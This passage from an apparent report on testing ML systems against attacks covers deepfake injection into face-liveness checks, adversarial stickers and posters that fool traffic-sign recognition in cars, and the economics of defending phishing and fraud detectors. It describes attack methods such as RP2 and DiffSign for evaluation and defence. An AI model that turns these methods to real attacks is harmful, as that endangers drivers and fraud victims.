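The specification separates the method of an injection attack, such as a virtual camera, from its instrument, the false picture or video being injected. A product can defend against the method, for example by refusing to run on a phone whose owner has removed the manufacturer's protections, or against the instrument, for example by examining the video for signs of a deepfake. The same deepfake can be injected by several methods, so a laboratory has to test combinations of method and instrument.

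CEN also asks testers to rate each attack by the effort it requires. The rating covers the time and expertise needed, knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the product and access to the victim's face. An attack that takes an expert two months gets a higher rating than one that takes a beginner an afternoon. Query counts leave out most of these factors, as the phishing contest showed.

The test laboratory iBeta began selling tests under the specification in 2026. Its staff explain the tests in *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a Biometric Update article that the laboratory paid for. Level 2 includes virtual cameras and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. At level 3, testers take control of a phone's operating system and replace the video inside its camera service. They try various ways to break in and measure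 system-level success, meaning it does not matter which part of the product stops them.

Testing under CEN's specification is closer to what a determined attacker does than running software on stored photos. Testers determine whether skilled people could find an attack that works within a given amount of effort, while NIST's figures show how often known attacks succeed.

iProov, a liveness vendor, reports the strongest public result. According to iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of users. A clean record means more when there were many attempts. A product that really misses 2% of attacks has about a 5% chance of stopping 150 in a row, if each attempt is independent, and a 55% chance of stopping 30. Forty days is a long time to spend on one product, but the number of days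 does not reveal the number or variety of attacks.

ISO's international standard, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in June 2026, and iBeta expects publication in 2027. CEN's specification is provisional, with an initial life of three years. Some rules already go further than the international standards. Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that ETSI's 119 461, a European technical specification for identity checks, requires injection testing and documented evidence of it.

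If cameras signed each picture with a secret key, the service could block many injections by rejecting any video without a valid signature. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider this technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, because so many webcams and phone cameras lack this protection.

### What outside testers add

A company that tests its own liveness check can choose easy attacks, leave out older phones and report an average. Companies could not make those choices in the tests run by NIST and DHS. Both agencies used the same two error rates, so buyers could compare products without relying on a vendor's definition of accuracy. They counted rejected users as well as missed attacks, so a product could not get a perfect score by rejecting everyone.

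The two agencies' methods suit different purposes. NIST gave every program identical pictures, so differences in the scores came from the software, and it could repeat the test on a new program at any time. But the pictures did not include a nervous user in a dark room or someone who gives up after 30 seconds. DHS found those problems by using volunteers, which meant it could test far fewer products. In its 2024 tests, active products did very well on security but less well on the other measures.

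A vendor that enters its liveness check in the DHS trials knows in advance that people will try to fool it and which error rates it has to meet. Banks' fraud models go through no comparable trials. Liveness checks are also easier than fraud models to test from outside, because a tester can try a mask or a photo on any company's product without needing customer records.

### An attacker who can try again

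A criminal can learn from a failed attempt in a way that a stored photo cannot. Suppose a product misses 1.7% of attacks, as Paravision's did, and each attempt has an independent 1.7% chance of success. A thief who may try 40 times then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.017)⁴⁰ ≈ 50%

A limit of three attempts reduces the chance of opening an account with a given stolen identity to about 5%. But a thief with 1,000 stolen identities could make three attempts with each and expect to open about 50 accounts. Few criminals would bother to perform up to 3,000 times in front of a phone, but someone who can inject video could have a program make the attempts.

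Real attempts are not independent. A mask that fails once will probably fail again under the same light, which lowers the thief's chances below what the calculation suggests. But he can also raise them by changing the light, the distance or the mask and keeping whatever works. A test with fixed attacks measures neither effect. NIST's zoomed pictures suggest that such changes can help him, since one small adjustment raised every program's error rate.

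NIST also used only publicly documented attacks, none of them designed to exploit a particular program. An attacker with a copy of a liveness model could search it for weaknesses, as researchers did with Chrome's image classifier. The published error rates don't measure how well a product would resist such an attack.

### Old results and missing names

Idemia's active product caught every attack in the 2024 trial and missed 3.3% in the next one. The company may have changed the product or its threshold, and DHS may have used harder attacks, so the results don't prove that the product got worse. They do show that a perfect score can be out of date by the next trial. NIST's results have a similar limit because its 82 entries were prototypes, and the versions on sale may behave differently.

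Attacks change as well. Under CEN's scheme, an attack that needs an expert gets a high rating, but the rating falls if someone publishes a tool that automates it. David Yambay of iBeta considers this a strength because the levels can keep up with technology. However, a product certified at level 2 last year may never have faced an attack that is now rated level 2. Vendors could deal with much of this by retesting after each important update. For passive software, NIST's method would make that fairly cheap, as long as somebody keeps adding new attacks to the stored collection.

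Buyers also need to know which product each result belongs to. NIST names the program behind each score, but DHS gives every product an alias and lets companies choose whether to identify their own. Companies with good results have a reason to do so. Paravision, ID R&D, Idemia and HyperVerge identified their products from the earlier trials. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* notes that Identy.io came forward after the 2025 rally despite missing one requirement; its other results were strong. Anonymity may persuade more companies to take part, but a bank using the product that missed 88% of photos and screens could not find that out from the published results.

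## Traffic sign recognition in cars

Many new cars use a camera and a neural network to read road signs. Depending on the car model, the system shows the sign on the dashboard, warns a speeding driver or changes the car's speed by itself. An attacker can alter what the camera records without touching the car.

Academic studies report that printed patches and posters can keep these networks from recognising a real sign (a hiding attack) or make them recognise a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). Until 2025, nearly all the evidence came from research models. That year, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, reported tests of four production cars. Most of the published attacks they tried had no effect.

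### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their classifier gave the sign the intended wrong label in every laboratory photo and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

A sign looks different from every distance and angle, so a change computed for one photo may fail on the next. Their method, RP2, therefore searches for a single pattern δ that works across many photos. It minimizes

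λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over photos of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

where f is the classifier, xᵢ is one photo, y\* is the label the attacker wants and J measures how far the classifier is from giving that label. M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales it to match the photo. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

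Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built themselves, which received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car's camera captures a whole street, so the car needs a detector, which finds and labels the objects in a picture. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photos and videos. Both recognised the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

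Lu and colleagues suggested that detectors are harder to fool because they never place the box around a sign exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. They found no evidence that anyone had fooled a detector with a physical object. Eykholt's team soon did so by extending RP2 to YOLO, and other groups published attacks on detectors in 2019 and 2022. But Lu and colleagues had already shown that testers can learn very little about a whole system from an attack's success rate against one component.

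### Four cars on sunny afternoons

Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks. They chose RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, because only these three had hidden physical signs from models the attacker had no access to. Using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as substitute models, they computed patches for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They tested the altered signs outdoors in bright afternoon sun and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the correct sign.

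The cars came from leading brands, and the researchers estimate that their tests covered at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and vehicle. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them.

Two out of 30 is 6.67%, so the remaining two combinations must have worked every time. None of the tested combinations had the average success rate. Most cars displayed the altered signs correctly, but some functions (a function is one car's ability to read one kind of sign) failed completely. Those functions were more vulnerable to transfer attacks than the research models were.

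The successes did not carry over to other cars or signs. The paper that introduced FTE had also reported fooling a commercial system, but Wang and colleagues found that this result did not generalise either. An attacker who knows which car a victim drives could still test patches on the same model of car until one worked.

### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, and the car was still displaying the sign 60 seconds later. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the sign no longer matters, for instance because the car has driven past. They call this spatial memorization and found it common in commercial systems.

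The memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a patch has no effect while the car is far away but works perfectly once it is close:

| Attack | Success in far half | Success in near half | Average | Outcome with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real sign | 0% | 100% | 50% | Fails, because the car has already stored the sign |
| Show a false sign | 0% | 100% | 50% | Succeeds, because the car stores the false sign |

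Researchers usually measure an attack by the share of video frames in which it works. Two attacks can both score 50% on this measure even though one always fails against the car's full recognition system and the other always succeeds.

A simplified illustration shows how fast the two diverge. Assume that a car has n separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and that an attack works at each moment with independent probability p. Then

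chance that a real sign stays hidden = pⁿ

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with an independent 90% chance of hiding a real sign at each of ten moments keeps it hidden throughout only 35% of the time, but an attack with just a 10% chance of making a false sign appear at each moment succeeds at least once 65% of the time.

| Success at each of ten moments | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
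|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

In practice, the moments are correlated because the view changes little from one frame to the next. If all ten always had the same outcome, an attack with a 90% success rate would hide the sign 90% of the time, and one with a 10% success rate would show a false sign only 10% of the time. Real results should fall between this case and full independence.

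### Measuring success with the memory included

The measures that Wang and colleagues propose take account of the car's position and speed. They divide the approach to the sign into segments and record how often the attack works in each, since a patch may work at 5 metres but not at 25. They also divide the approach into memory segments of length

v × t

where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it must detect a sign before storing it. A hiding attack succeeds only if it works at every moment that could trigger the memory. An appearing attack needs to work at only one.

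Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, can read signs from 30 metres away and needs 0.2 seconds to store one. It covers 3 metres in that time, so the approach contains ten 3-metre memory segments. If the attack works 90% of the time in each segment, the simplified model gives a 35% chance of hiding the sign. At half the speed there are 20 segments, and the chance falls to 12% if the success rate in each stays the same. A patch that works on a fast road may therefore fail in slow traffic.

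In the paper's analysis, the gap in success rate between making a false sign appear and hiding a real one can reach 93.8 percentage points or more. For example, if each attack had a 50% chance of success at each of five independent moments, a false sign would appear 96.9% of the time and a real one would stay hidden 3.1% of the time. The paper also found that the usual measure can misstate success against the whole recognition system by about 50 percentage points, as in the two-segment example.

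Published attacks succeeded much less often when Wang and colleagues rescored them this way. With white-box access to a research model, the success rate fell from about 56% to about 7%. Sign-hiding attacks that had to transfer to another model succeeded about 13% of the time. A transfer attack should be harder than a white-box one, so the 7% and 13% figures presumably cover different attacks or conditions.

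The new measures also changed which ideas looked useful. Some refinements that had raised success by more than 20% under the old measure added only about 1% under the new one. For some papers, the hiding attack looked easier than the appearing attack under the old measure but was much harder against the whole system.

RP2's formula helps explain this. It minimizes the average error over many photos, so a patch can score well even if it fails at a few distances. If a car has a memory, one such failure is enough for it to store the sign. An attacker who knew about the memory could instead improve the patch at the distance where it worked worst.

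### What the four-car test leaves open

None of the three attacks had been redesigned in this way, so the 6.67% measures how well published attacks transfer to cars, not the best an attacker could do. It also covers only two kinds of sign, in good light. The tests on cars focused on hiding signs, which the memory makes harder, so the low figure is weak evidence that cars would resist false signs.

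Wang and colleagues describe the memory as one major factor that might explain the failures, along with the difficulty of transferring patches to unknown models. The dashboard alone can't distinguish these causes, because a car will display the altered stop sign whether the patch never worked or failed at only one moment. Testing the sign at a series of fixed distances, and clearing the memory each time, would show how often the patch fooled the network itself.

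The university's announcement made the study sound more alarming. UC Irvine (2025) said the researchers had shown that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles, and it mentioned Waymo's robotaxis, although the tests were on consumer cars. It did not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations had failed. Ningfei Wang, the lead author, was more specific in the announcement, saying that the memory makes hiding a sign harder but spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected".

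### Posters that cars read as signs

Later that year, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) tested false signs on production cars. Wang and one of his co-authors from the earlier study also worked on this one, so the two are not fully independent.

The DiffSign attack produces posters that resemble street art or advertising. It uses a text-to-image model, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a written description. The researchers describe a stop sign with something else, such as a ghost, in place of the wording. A program runs the picture through a research detector and uses the gradient to adjust the starting noise until the detector reports a stop sign. A second term in the search keeps the picture close to the "ghost" part of the description, because the word "STOP" otherwise tends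 to reappear.

The image model had learned little about Chinese speed limit signs, and posters imitating them at first fooled the detector only 14.6% of the time. Starting from a picture of a real sign raised the rate to 82.5%.

The team printed the posters at 60 by 60 centimetres and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at various angles and in sun, cloud and darkness. Research detectors reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate for the stop sign poster was lowest at night, at 47.8%, while the rate for the speed limit poster stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

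They then drove two cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each scenario, moving each car away between runs to clear the previous sign from its system. Both brands' systems displayed signs that weren't there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning that children were crossing. The overall success rate was 97%, consistent with one failure in 30 drives.

In the earlier tests, Wang and colleagues tried to hide real signs, while Ma and colleagues made false ones appear, which is easier when a car remembers the signs it detects. The two studies also used different patches and at least partly different signs, so their results don't show that cars became worse at reading signs. It is unclear how much of the 97% came from Ma and colleagues' new method, because they did not report trying older posters on the same two cars.

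They also argue that the memory would raise the 47.8% success rate at night to 100% for the whole system. That would be true if the detector reported a stop sign for long enough at some point on each approach, but they tested the cars only on a sunny afternoon.

### From the dashboard to the brakes

A falsely recognised sign is not necessarily dangerous, because the car may only show it on the dashboard, and the driver can see that there is no real sign. In a more automated car, other software tracks objects and plans the route before the car brakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the complete driving system. Facebook's layered defences can similarly stop spammers who get past one of them.

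Ma and colleagues ran a braking simulation ten times for each poster. The car stopped every time for the DiffSign poster and never for the three older kinds. In separate road tests, one of the older posters fooled a detector only from about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from up to 30 metres. In the simulation, that older poster took effect too late for the car to respond. A brief detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but it has to come early enough to affect the driving.

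Nobody has reported testing whether a false 5 km/h sign makes the production cars from either study brake suddenly on a fast road. Such a test would need a closed track. Ma and colleagues warn that sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.

An attacker can also use much simpler methods, such as removing a stop sign or covering it with a bag to hide it, or putting up a copy of a real sign to create a false one. People might not notice a patch or poster, however. Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people about the DiffSign images. Only 21% thought the images contained a real sign, but fewer than half (41%) thought such images were likely to appear in daily life. Most people would apparently find the posters odd, although a passing driver has less time to look than a survey participant.

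### Defences that remove real signs too

A defence against false signs must not remove real ones. Ma and colleagues tested three programs that detect and remove adversarial patches before recognition. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of real signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of real signs, but the attack still worked 83% of the time. The attack's posters resemble ordinary signs so closely that the programs tended to remove both or keep both.

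Ma and colleagues suggest making detectors rely more on text. Removing the word from a stop sign made people much less likely to recognise it, whereas detectors relied more on shape and colour. If a detector required readable text, an attacker would have to include some on the poster, which would make the poster easier for people to spot.

Manufacturers could also require a car to detect a sign for longer before storing it in memory. A brief false detection would then do less harm, but a hiding attack would have to succeed at fewer moments. In the simplified model, halving the number of moments from ten to five lowers the overall success of an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment from 65% to 41%, but raises that of a hiding attack that works 90% of the time from 35% to 59%. A manufacturer that tested only one kind of attack could make the other easier without noticing.

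### Newer attacks, mostly on research models

Researchers keep finding new ways to alter signs. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts patches along a sign's edge, where drivers are less likely to look, and tests them on four recognition networks. Other attacks use infrared light, which cameras can pick up but people can't see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) attaches an infrared display to the sign and reports high success rates against 12 models. The attacker can switch the display on and change its picture, so the sign could look normal until a particular car approached.

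*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses infrared light to make models trained on two standard academic datasets misread one sign as another, for example a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In a car that remembers the signs it recognises, this could be as hard as hiding the sign completely, because the car may store the stop sign if it recognises it even briefly before the attack takes effect.

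The sticker attack from 2018 is also still used as a test. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested classifiers on photos of a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars attached, taken from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with a new defence read it correctly in 12. The farthest photo was taken from 4.58 metres, which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers in about 0.3 seconds. A car that stores the signs it detects would normally have stored this one before getting that close, so the photos are weak evidence of whether the bars could hide the sign from an approaching car.

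The two-car test by Ma and colleagues appears to be the latest on production vehicles, and no manufacturer seems to have responded publicly to either study. Wang and colleagues informed the companies concerned but kept the results for each car anonymous. They named five models and said that the four they tested were among them. Anonymity protects owners from anyone looking for an easy target, but owners cannot learn whether their own car failed every time, and other researchers cannot check whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

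## What organisations test and whether they should test more

Outsiders cannot tell whether carmakers test their own systems with altered signs. For companies in general, the best evidence comes from researchers who asked the people who build and secure models.

### What practitioners told researchers

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, mostly in the United States and Europe. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to protecting models from attack. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their models. One security analyst named targeted phishing and ordinary malware as the main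 threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The researchers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most academic work. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that people thought of poisoning because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. Many security analysts also wrongly assumed that popular machine-learning libraries came with protection against attacks.

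To find out why defences are so rare, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, for about 80 minutes each. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. One had tested a model for such attacks before release, and none monitored a deployed model for them. Another promised colleagues a treat if they could break a model, but people typing in odd values are unlikely to find the inputs that a gradient-based attack would.

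Some participants misjudged the danger. One, whose company let outsiders query its models, believed an attacker would first have to break into its servers. Others had no time, could not accept any loss of accuracy, or thought security was somebody else's job. A defence contractor, the only participant whose projects had to deal with such attacks, said in-house experts cost millions of dollars a year.

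Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They asked what outsiders could access and compared the answers with what published attacks require, but did not ask whether companies tested their models. The table shows how many queries an outsider could make and how many query attacks on classifiers needed that many. About 19% of participants did not answer.

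| Queries open to an outsider | Share of participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of these attacks would fail against a model that allowed fewer than 100 queries, but 15.6% of participants set no query limit. Only 4.1% reported a system in which outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Participants who knew more about security did not report stricter limits on access, so Grosse and colleagues think other considerations, perhaps the business model, determine how much access outsiders get.

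The companies that matter most here make detectors for malware, phishing or fraud, and these studies are weak evidence of how many of them test against evasion. About ten of the organisations in the 2020 study were in cybersecurity, as were 13.7% of the participants in the 2023 survey, but neither study reports their answers separately. None of Mink's participants said they worked on a security product, and many built models for tasks such as sales forecasting, which few people have a reason to attack. The answers are also at least three years old.

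### The case against making robustness a priority

A robust model is hard for an attacker to fool. Adversarial training is the usual way to build one, and practitioners object mainly to its cost.

In the 2022 exchange described earlier, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos asked of adversarial examples, "why prioritize this one?" He regards cybercrime as a business in which criminals choose whatever earns the most for the least work. Apruzzese and colleagues turn this view into a procedure. The defender first estimates how likely an attack is from the attacker's expected costs and gains, then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to estimate the risk. A defence is worth building only if it costs much less than the losses it prevents.

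Research papers seldom include these estimates. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27% did not mention costs, and only 20% included experiments on real systems. The papers showed that many attacks were possible, but seldom whether a criminal would find them worthwhile.

In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic objection into a formula. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are adversarial, and all of those fool it. A robust model handles adversarial inputs as well as any others, but its accuracy is lower by z. If every error costs the same, the robust model does better only when

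z < p × A

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are adversarial, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The company also has to pay for the training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. If the robust model in this example loses half a percentage point, it makes 4,500 fewer errors per million inputs than the ordinary model. At an extra $90,000 per million inputs, the company breaks even only if each error costs at least $20.

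Errors seldom all cost the same, however. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, an honest customer may return the money, or a court may order repayment, but a thief may already have moved it abroad. When a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10, and ignoring the cost of training, the robust model would remain the better choice until its accuracy fell below about 86.3%. The choice of model therefore depends heavily on p and k, and a company that doesn't look for attacks won't know either value.

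Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, but they make exceptions for governments, banks and firms whose models end up in other companies' products. They also except models that attackers can take apart at home. Their example is an antivirus product from Cylance, which used a list of trusted files to avoid false alarms. Outsiders extracted the list and added strings from it to malware, which the product then labelled harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences in that case. Many of the detectors described earlier fall under these exceptions, so the paper is a weaker argument against protecting them than its title suggests.

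### Changing the system around the model

For everyone else, Raff and colleagues recommend making attacks harder without changing how the model learns. A service can ask for a credit card or a registered key before it answers queries. It can add handwritten rules that are hard to get around, or retrain the model every few months so that attacks prepared against the old version may fail. To prevent poisoning, staff can cryptographically sign each training example and its label, which exposes any later tampering.

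None of these measures is a complete defence. Criminals can use stolen credit cards, and attacks often survive retraining, as those on Gmail's file-type model did. A signature proves that nobody altered an example after staff signed it, but it would not expose examples poisoned before signing, such as the correctly labelled programs in the study of drift detectors. Still, these measures reduce accuracy only slightly, and a company can combine several.

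Raff and colleagues examine a case in which criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They would have required fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key. Either would probably have stopped more fraud than a better face model. But a bank that lets customers open accounts from home does so to spare them a visit, which registration in person would require.

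Their most useful suggestion for any detector is a random audit, in which experts carefully check a sample of the model's decisions. This puts an upper limit on p, the share of inputs that are attacks. If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. But a service that handles a million inputs a day could still receive up to 1,000 attacks a day, and the audit doesn't show that those attacks are harmless. Experts may also label an attack correctly without noticing that somebody designed it to mislead the model.

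### The case for worst-case testing

Many researchers think a test should assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, because secrets leak. The hidden features of Chrome's phishing filter stayed secret for about twelve hours. In another case Raff and colleagues discuss, outsiders copied Proofpoint's spam filter using information the product wrote into each email, then used the copy to evade the original. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

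Raff and colleagues reply that a leak is seldom enough to defeat a system. The people who copied Proofpoint's filter had not attacked the other parts of its detection system. In tests by Richards and colleagues, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those who had the model. This argument is strong for a face check that locks an account after three attempts, but weak for spam, where delivering one message in three is very profitable.

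Supporters of worst-case testing also argue that attackers adapt, so a company can't infer next year's attacks from last year's. In Raff and colleagues' formula, p is fixed, but in practice it would rise after somebody found a trick that worked and sold it. Raff and colleagues partly concede this point. They expect attacks on the model to become the cheapest way in once a company has fixed its easier weaknesses, and they want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Berlin would answer that defenders also adapt, and can do so within hours.

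Few incidents have been recorded, though Mink and colleagues think the reports may understate the number of attacks, because attacks are hard to detect and companies have only recently begun to audit their models. Their interviews support this, since a company that doesn't monitor its model will have nothing to report. But the same argument could be made no matter how few attacks there were, so it cannot show that hidden attacks are common. Random audits could help establish how common attacks are if companies published the results.

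### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about whether attacking the model is easier than the alternatives. A malware author can buy a packer, a program that scrambles a file's contents, and Raff and colleagues consider this easier than any attack based on machine learning. The phishing pages that confused a commercial detector also mostly used crude tricks. The main counterexample is Gmail's file-type model, whose weights were public. The answer varies so much between systems that a general rule about what real attackers do is a poor guide to any one of them.

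The feedback a tester receives matters almost as much. Both sides could accept a test in which the tester gets exactly the feedback that a customer or criminal would. A second test with full access would show how much the company depends on keeping the model secret.

Researchers often treat a drop in accuracy of one or two percentage points as minor, but for a mail service or a bank it can mean thousands of angry customers a day, whether or not anyone attacks. A practitioner may therefore be right to reject a defence that lowers accuracy, even if the attack is real.

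But this argument is about robust training, and testing requires far less work. A test takes a few people a few weeks and doesn't change the model's accuracy. Raff and colleagues recommend that organisations at high risk catalogue the plausible attacks on each model, and they think red teaming and design changes would have been enough in most of the cases they examined. Their formula also assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, which a company can check only by attacking its own model. A company that relies on a detector to stop criminals from stealing money should therefore test it, even if it never trains a robust model. For the sales forecaster, an hour spent listing possible attackers may be enough. Bank supervisors could start asking for such tests as part of model validation.

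### If software does the attacker's work

The economic argument depends on the cost of skilled labour, so it would weaken if AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a task with little supervision) could do the work. An agent that could build a tool with varied output, the part Berlin considered expensive, would make attacks cheaper. It might also make unpopular targets worth attacking, because a criminal would no longer have to recoup the cost of weeks of an expert's time from each one.

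Attackers who use agents would still need accounts, stolen cards or a copy of the product. Cheap labour helps most where attempts are free and feedback is quick, as in the phishing contest, and least against a system like Facebook's, where each experiment can lose the attacker an account.

The time an attack takes is also easy to measure. A company can give the same detector to a security expert, a beginner, and a beginner with an AI agent, all with the same query limit, and record how many hours each needs to defeat it. If the beginner with the agent is nearly as fast as the expert, the company should revise its estimate of who might attack.

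### A test plan for one detector

A hypothetical mail service for small businesses handles two million legitimate messages a day. A separate system first checks the sender's reputation. The service's phishing classifier then scores each message, blocks the highest-scoring ones and puts a warning on the next-highest group.

The plan first describes the attacker, who wants a customer to open a working link to a fake login page. He doesn't know the model, but he has bought a mailbox on the service, so he can send himself messages and see whether they arrive. He can change the wording, pictures, link and sending address. The company gives its testers 20 attempts per message and five working days. A second group of testers gets the model itself, to show what would happen if it leaked.

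The company then counts a message as a success only if it reaches the inbox without a warning, its link works and most of a small panel of readers find it believable. Testers start with 100 phishing messages that the service currently blocks, so they cannot count messages it would have missed anyway as successes. They send every message to mailboxes the company controls.

They try cheap methods first, because a criminal would. Suppose the results are as follows:

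| Method | Passed the classifier | Met the full definition of success | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | None |
| Rewording without feedback | 12 of 100 | 9 of 100 | Half a day |
| Rewording guided by the mailbox | 52 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 4 days |
| Full access to the model | 97 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 9 days |

The 31% comes from only 100 messages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 41%. Even so, feedback clearly helps the attacker a great deal, and full access to the model helps even more. The company therefore has reason to guard the model, although its other defences would still stop many of the messages.

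Next, the company compares how each remedy affects attacks and legitimate mail. Suppose adversarial training cuts the 31 successes to 15 but raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.15%, wrongly blocking another 1,000 messages a day. Suppose also that suspending new mailboxes that receive one rejected phishing message after another cuts the successes to 14 and blocks no legitimate mail. The company should suspend such mailboxes first and consider adversarial training only if 14 is still too many.

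The testers also check the system's logs. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that an organisation carry out the attacks it fears most and check that staff can trace each one in the logs. If nobody at the mail service noticed four days of probing, the service should not be reassured by having no known past incidents. A monthly audit of randomly chosen delivered messages would give it better evidence.

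Finally, the company saves the 31 successful messages and runs them against every new version of the classifier. Siva Kumar and colleagues propose building automated attacks of this kind into the software testing and release process. A new version may block the saved messages only because it has learned to recognise them, so testers should also attack again with the original budget after each major update and whenever the threshold or the reputation check changes. Suppose that six months later only one of the 31 saved messages gets through, but the testers succeed with 27 of 100 new ones. Rerunning only the saved messages would not have shown that the update had undone most of the earlier improvement.

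## Why evaluation effort has concentrated on generative models

Much recent work on testing AI concerns generative models, which produce text, pictures or actions. Chatbots are the best-known example. The evidence only partly supports the idea that researchers and governments dropped classifiers to study chatbots. Academic researchers paid little attention to deployed detectors even before chatbots became popular, some public agencies still test classifiers thoroughly, and outsiders know very little about what companies test in private.

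### Counting the papers

The best evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a survey by Apruzzese and colleagues of 88 security papers from 2019 to 2021. Only a fifth of the papers tested real systems, and 63% used image data. Only 5%, or about four papers in three years, dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. That is a small share for security conferences, although researchers also publish work on detectors elsewhere.

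The papers covered a narrow range of models too, since 89% considered only deep learning, which excludes random forests such as PDFrate.

Some researchers objected to these priorities. In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, said that researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. He expected malware detectors to be hard to study, because an outsider can make almost no queries and doesn't know which features the detector uses. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, similarly complained that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers in six years, yet models outside dedicated security products got very little security attention.

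Several people have counted papers since then, but each used a different definition:

| What they counted | Period | Papers | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on machine learning and defences, at four security conferences | 2019–2021 | 88 | 2 |
| Language-model security, at the same four conferences | 2022 to about September 2026 | More than 420 | 7 |
| Attacks on language models and their safety, mostly preprints | January 2023 to June 2026 | 932 | 22 |
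| Adversarial examples of all kinds, preprints | 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 2,806 | 244 |
| New attacks on models that read tables of data | 2018–2024 | 53 | Under 1 |

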